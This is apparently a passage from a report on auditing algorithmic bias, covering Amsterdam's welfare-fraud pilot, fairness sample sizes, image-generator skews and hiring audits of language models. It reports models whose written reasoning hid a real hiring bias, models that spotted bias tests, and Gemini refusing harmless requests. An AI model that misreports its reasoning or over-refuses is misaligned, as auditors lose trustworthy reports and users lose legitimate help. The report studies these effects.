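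The available data can't settle the matter. EU data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differ from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. The totals also cover only one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how the model treated migrant women.

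Accounts of the pilot's design differ. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the city would have known much less about the cases that the model missed.

### A trial without consequences

Amsterdam was right to begin with a trial that couldn't hurt anyone, but it needed to repeat the trial with the reweighted model. A developer can run a model on new applications without acting on its results, while caseworkers go on deciding as before. This shows how many people the model would flag at the base rate in real applications. If caseworkers flag 7% of applications, or about 28 of the first 400, a model that flagged 60 would be failing at one of the city's main aims. The city could have found such a problem before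 any applicant faced an extra investigation.

Experts should examine the cases that only the model flags, those that only the caseworkers flag, and a random sample of those that neither flags. They shouldn't know which group a case comes from, since knowing that a computer flagged it could affect their judgement.

### Limits and sample sizes

Before the trial starts, the people responsible should decide which gaps matter and how large each may be, because it is easy to pick a favourable measure once the results arrive. Even a fair model will often fail one of many tests. With eight independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about a third.

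Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest basing the tolerated gap on the process the model would replace, which in Amsterdam would be the caseworkers' gap. A model with a smaller gap would then be an improvement, even if the gap wasn't zero.

Their formula also gives the number of cases needed to detect a gap. For a measure that is a share of the whole group, and with the best split between the two groups, it is

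cases needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × (s₁ + s₂) ÷ (real gap − tolerated gap))²

where s is the square root of share × (1 − share) for each group. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the model wrongly flags 15% of men and 18.3% of women, s is 0.357 for men and 0.387 for women. With no tolerated gap, the calculation is

(2.80 × 0.744 ÷ 0.033)² ≈ 4,000 applications

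That is two and a half times as many as the pilot had. At the pilot's pace, collecting that many would take roughly seven to ten months, so the 12 months de Koning wanted would probably have been enough. With a tolerated gap of 1 point, the city would need about 8,200 applications to show that the real gap was larger.

Detecting a gap between groups in the share of cases missed takes far more data, because only the positive applications count. If 5% of applications are positive and the model misses 40% of them in one group and 50% in the other, detecting the difference takes about 15,400 applications, and somebody has to find out the true outcome for each. Small groups, such as migrant women in one district, may never provide enough cases. A city can then only look at individual decisions and complaints.

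A test may find no significant gap only because its sample was too small. Singh and colleagues note that people who test their own models may prefer to assume the gap is above the limit until the data show otherwise. This is a better rule for deciding whether to launch a model, because a developer would gain nothing from using a small sample.

### Random checks and feedback

If an agency investigates only flagged cases after launch, it never learns which cases the model misses. Suppose Smart Check left 1,400 applications unflagged and 3% of them deserved investigation. A random check of 200 would find about six, too few to compare groups. If the real share were 10%, the same check would find about 20, enough to notice the difference. The checks can be simple, such as a second reading of the documents without a home visit.

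Random checks also protect the next version of the model from skewed data. In the fraud example, 20% of both groups committed fraud, but the model flagged 400 people in D and nobody in C. If investigators checked only those people and found all the fraud among them, the new records would show 140 cases in D and none in C. A model retrained on those records would predict no fraud in C, and later records would seem to confirm it. Random checks in both groups would reveal the mistake.

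### Changes after launch

A model's performance gaps between groups can change even if nobody changes the model. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on American veterans' operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and hospital readmission within 30 days. They then followed the models every quarter until 2023, with 1.7 million operations in all. Over that time the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, and women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. Some of the performance gaps by race and sex changed too.

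The researchers also tried correcting the models whenever the scores became less accurate for patients overall. The corrections sometimes restored equal performance between groups and sometimes widened the gaps. An agency should therefore test an update separately for each group, as it would a new model.

One check wouldn't be enough for hiring either. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use commercial software to draw up shortlists. The gap between men and women in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor would have reached quite different conclusions in 2017 and 2022. The data aren't enough to tell whether the software, the staff or the applicants changed, partly because the supplier kept its matching method secret. The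 EU's AI Act will require developers of such systems to monitor them after launch, but Galdón-Clavell reports that an agreement in May 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

An agency should track the share of people flagged, the share of flags that prove correct, the base rate found in random checks, and the gaps it has set limits for. The number of flags gives the earliest warning because the agency can count them before it knows the outcomes. In the first months of the Covid pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and the model was temporarily switched off.

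### When to stop

Amsterdam judged its pilot by whether the model was unbiased and whether it outperformed caseworkers, but neither criterion defines how large a gap is too large. No test could have let de Koning say "definitely" that the model didn't discriminate. In an October 2023 letter to the city's audit office, sent after the pilot had ended, the city's executive agreed to discuss with the council how much certainty about bias to aim for (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

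A stopping rule should cover cases where the evidence is unclear. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the measured gap is 3.3. After 1,600 applications, the real gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 7 points. After 4,000, it would probably be between 1 and 5.6, which shows that there is a gap but not that it exceeds the limit. The city could agree in advance to extend the trial to 4,000 applications and then stop unless the whole range was below the limit. It should also set its review dates in advance, because checking every week and stopping at the first bad figure would eventually reject even a fair model. The city should suspend the model at once if an applicant is seriously harmed or the number of flags suddenly jumps.

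Some people oppose using such a model even in a trial. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organisation wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and wants public bodies to stop using it now. Even a large trial can't settle the objection that the state shouldn't judge people by how others like them behaved. De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A false positive there would do much less harm, since it might only mean an unnecessary letter.

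When a model is stopped, another process also has to take its place. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has postponed a promised report on their biases several times. The national benefits agency, UWV, has a similar problem with its fines. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis found the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis since December, and the minister called for an investigation only after journalists reported it in October.

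## Judging generated text and images, where no single answer is correct

A request for "a photo of a doctor" has no single correct picture, so a reviewer can't compare false positive rates, false negative rates or positive predictive values. Those measures worked for Smart Check because each application either deserved investigation or didn't. For generated images, the reviewer can only choose a reference distribution and compare many pictures with it.

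### Three references for the same output

Reviewers mostly compare the output with real-world frequencies, such as the share of women among working doctors; with an ideal, such as equal numbers of men and women; or with the facts the request fixes, as when somebody asks for a particular historical scene.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four image models that Gupta and Brown tested, showed men in 45 of its 100 pictures of teachers. The model passes if the target is equal shares, because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, but it fails if the target is the American workforce, where only 26% of elementary school teachers are men. If the request had been for Anne Sullivan teaching Helen Keller, all 45 pictures of men would have been wrong.

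The size of a skew also depends on which real-world frequencies it is compared with. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* found a 12-point excess of men in stereotypically male professions, which falls to 8.5 points when compared with global labour data. The word "cleaner" could mean a janitor (29% of American janitors are women) or a housekeeper (89%). Gupta and Brown's models showed women in only 8–20% of their pictures of cleaners, which is too few by either figure. A skew is much easier to call a fault when it departs from every plausible reference than when it departs from only one.

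Even an accurate reference may be the wrong target. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out that 5% of American lawyers are Black, and ask whether a model should match that figure or show a more equal future. They leave the choice to the schools and companies that use the pictures.

### Why models repeat the likeliest answer

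Suppose that 70% of cases are X, and a model has to guess a case with no other information. If it always answers X, it is right 70% of the time. If it answers X in a random 70% of its guesses, it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Scoring each guess separately therefore favours a model that always answers X. But if 100 people each ask for an example and all get X, the examples leave out the 30% of cases that are something else. The model can't correct for this across conversations, because each one usually starts afresh.

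In this way a slim majority can become a large skew, which may partly explain Gupta and Brown's pictures of scientists.

The tendency to repeat the most common real case can't be the whole explanation. If it were, every generated teacher would be a woman, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew women in only 17% of its pictures of teachers. The pictures and captions that image models learn from may already be skewed. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites studies showing that Google's image search under-represents women across many occupations. A model that learns from such pictures can reproduce a majority that exists in the pictures but not in the occupation.

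Training on human preferences can narrow the output further. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how a language model first learns to match the distribution of its training text, and how this distribution then collapses when developers train the model towards answers that people prefer. The arithmetic is simple. If answer X earns a reward of 1.0 and answer Y earns 0.9, any mixture of the two earns less on average than X alone. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and in theory the best compromise is then

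new odds of X = old odds of X × e^(difference in reward ÷ weight of the penalty)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that originally chose X 70% of the time would choose it 86% of the time. With a weight of 0.05, it would choose X 95% of the time, although people only slightly prefer it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward concentrates the output on a few answers even when many are valid.

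A model may also state the right frequencies and still fail to follow them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small language model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 68%. It could state most distributions correctly, and larger models were no better at sampling from them. Changing the prompt or the way the model picks its words removed at most 19% of the error.

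Their remedy is to generate a group of answers to one prompt and reward each answer by how under-produced it is:

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

If the target is 70% X and 90% of the other answers are X, another X earns −0.4, while a Y earns +0.4. After this training, the probability of heads fell to 4%, which is a large improvement but still eight times too high.

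The coin example was also an error in favour of the rare outcome, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that models always lean towards the common one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the data, and that further training can correct either problem.

### What audits of pictures and profiles have found

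Newer image models don't steadily get closer to the workforce's gender balance. Across the 20 occupations in Gupta and Brown's study, the share of pictures showing men was 77% for the two oldest versions of Stable Diffusion, 81% for the third (SDXL), and 70% for the fourth. In the ten occupations that women have historically dominated, 58% of all the pictures showed men. The gap between the pictures and the workforce was largest for social workers. Women make up 82% of social workers, but two of the models drew women only about 20% of the time.

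Other products show that such skews aren't inevitable. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared two image generators with Finnish occupational statistics. In occupations with a fairly even gender balance, 48% of the people in Ideogram's pictures were women, compared with 3% in DALL·E 3's. In occupations where more than 90% of workers are women, the figures were 98% and 47%. Midjourney was closer to DALL·E 3, drawing a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) prompted it with just the job title.

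Auditing race is harder, partly because it requires labelling the people in the pictures. Mucher and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore", with three image models. They used another model to label each person's apparent race and compared the results with American census data. To match the census, 31% of the images from FLUX Schnell, 31% from Imagen 4 Fast and 45% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo would have had to show someone from another racial group. All three models showed too few Black people.

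By that measure Stable Diffusion was the worst of the three, but it produced the widest range of skin tones. The labels were least reliable for Hispanic people, whom the labelling model and two human reviewers often classified differently. In all three models, the faces labelled Black looked more alike than those of other groups, a problem that simple counts don't show.

Van der Linden and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The models mostly gave each occupation a single gender, which fits the tendency to repeat the most likely answer. But compared with labour statistics, they underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Nearly all the housekeepers in the profiles were Hispanic.

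White workers would have been too common if the models had repeated the largest group in each job. They weren't, so some other influence must have been stronger. Developers' efforts to make the output more diverse are a plausible cause, though the audit didn't test this. If they are the cause, they didn't help Black workers.

### Over-correction

Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people in February 2024, three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported complaints about historically inaccurate pictures of people of colour. Gemini had produced pictures of racially diverse Second World War German soldiers and of female popes, according to *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025).

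Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, so Google had in effect applied an ideal where it should have followed the facts. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

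*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same trade-off in DALL·E 3, using 756 fact-checked cases. Instructing the model to be diverse increased the number of demographic groups in its historical pictures but made the pictures less accurate.

Friedrich and colleagues separately measure whether a model leaves out possible groups and whether it shows incorrect ones. Their test has 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "CEO", and 40 that fix one of them, such as "pope". Recall is the share of possible groups that a model shows, so a model that draws only male CEOs has a recall of 50% for gender. Precision is the share of the groups it shows that are correct, so a model that draws both male and female popes has a precision of 50%.

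Most of the tested models had high precision and low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but more often changed a gender or race that the prompt had specified. The best results came from asking a language model which genders and races would suit the prompt, then adding a suitable one to the prompt before generating the picture. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 this improved both precision and recall, so the Gemini failure wasn't an unavoidable result of increasing diversity.

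Someone still has to decide which details the facts settle. The test treats "president of the United States" as male, which is right for past presidents but wrong for a film set in 2040.

### Treating groups differently when the facts call for it

Language models can make the opposite mistake of ignoring real differences between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of US military conscription, which has applied only to men. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models rewarded treating every group the same.

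"Fairness through Difference Awareness" introduces a test with 16,000 questions in eight sets. In half of the questions the right answer depends on the group, and in the other half it doesn't. Some questions are factual, such as whether a synagogue may require its director to be a Reform Jew. Others depend on values, such as whether there should be extra efforts to recruit Black management analysts.

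Two models that scored at least 95% on older fairness tests rarely scored above 75% on these. Instructions to avoid bias generally made the models worse at recognising differences, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide, before answering, whether group membership matters. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on the recruitment questions. The middle column can be calculated from the other two because half of the questions are of each kind.

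| Prompt | Correct when groups should be treated differently | Correct when they should be treated the same | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| Asked to answer again, usually with a reminder about bias | 25% | 91% | 58% |
| Asked first whether the group matters | 90% | 14% | 52% |

Each prompt reduces one kind of error and increases the other without improving the model's overall judgement, so the changes look like moving a threshold. Always answering "treat them the same" would score 50%. The two-step method did raise this model's overall accuracy, from 60% to 69%, on a set of questions about which of two phrases is more harmful. A developer who adds a fairness instruction should therefore test it on both kinds of question.

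### Choosing a reference and varying the output

The purpose of the output should determine the reference.

| Use | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Simulated survey answers, test data, pictures of a real workforce | Real frequencies for a stated place and date |
| Careers posters, textbooks, stock pictures | A target that the publisher chooses and states openly |
| Historical scenes, named people, details given in the request | The facts |
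| One guess about one unknown case | The likeliest answer, preferably with its probability |

American public bodies have an extra reason to be careful when they choose an ideal. Mucher and colleagues warn that requiring AI companies to meet demographic targets could be compelled speech, which the Constitution rarely allows. Measuring the output and publishing the comparison carries less risk.

Variation makes sense when many answers are valid and many people will see the results. Models are bad at choosing at random, so a developer shouldn't rely on telling them to do so. It's safer to have an ordinary program choose the attribute at random and add it to the prompt, but only after checking that the request leaves the attribute open. To match the scientific workforce, for instance, the program would ask for a woman in 48% of requests for a scientist.

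The checks need several wordings of the prompt and enough output for each. Gupta and Brown used 20 pictures for each wording of each occupation. If a model draws men 77% of the time, a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so chance alone could make two wordings look quite different.

Sometimes the user should choose. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify a gender, and Wang and colleagues recommend offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" rather than silently picking one. Letting the user choose works well when a wrong guess would matter and the choice takes a second. For a picture of someone walking a dog, a question would be a nuisance, and showing several different people would be enough.

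### When a skew becomes a decision about a person

A skewed set of pictures misrepresents a group. A skew can also keep an applicant from getting a job when a language model rates them, estimates their salary or writes a summary that a recruiter relies on. The natural reference in such cases is equal treatment, meaning the same qualifications should get the same result. Researchers test this by giving a model résumés that are identical except for the name.

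In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call candidates for 6,006 real job advertisements. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called candidates with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

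More realistic prompts can reveal larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that several models showed little bias when given a simple prompt that told them not to discriminate. When the prompt also included details such as the company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't reveal the bias. Removing names wasn't enough to prevent it, because models could infer race from details such as attendance at a historically Black college.

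The kind of output a model has to produce also matters. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording. For example, the male versions used "decisive" and the female versions used "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. An employer would need to ask whether being "decisive" is relevant to the job.

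In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant gap between groups in any of their 36 planned comparisons. This doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because the prompts were minimal and the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, far more than a top-10% rule would allow.

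Their study also gives a reason to distrust simple audits. When the models saw four identical applications under different names, they always ranked them equally, and when asked openly they usually identified the request as a test for bias. They almost never identified it as a test when the applications varied in quality. The first candidate listed also gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

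An employer should test the exact prompt it will use, with its own job descriptions and selection rate, and shuffle the order of candidates. It should compare the selection rates of different groups as a ratio as well as in percentage points, because a 3-point gap matters much more when the model shortlists 10% of applicants than when it shortlists 56%.

Equal treatment of identical résumés doesn't show that a rating is any good, because a model could ignore names completely and still rate applicants on something unrelated to the job, or on something that rules out one group more often, as the plaintiffs in the Workday lawsuit allege. A rating that decides who gets an interview is a score with a threshold, so the employer needs a recorded outcome it can trust, a check that higher ratings mean better performance, a judgement of how serious each kind of error is, and a comparison of errors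 between groups.
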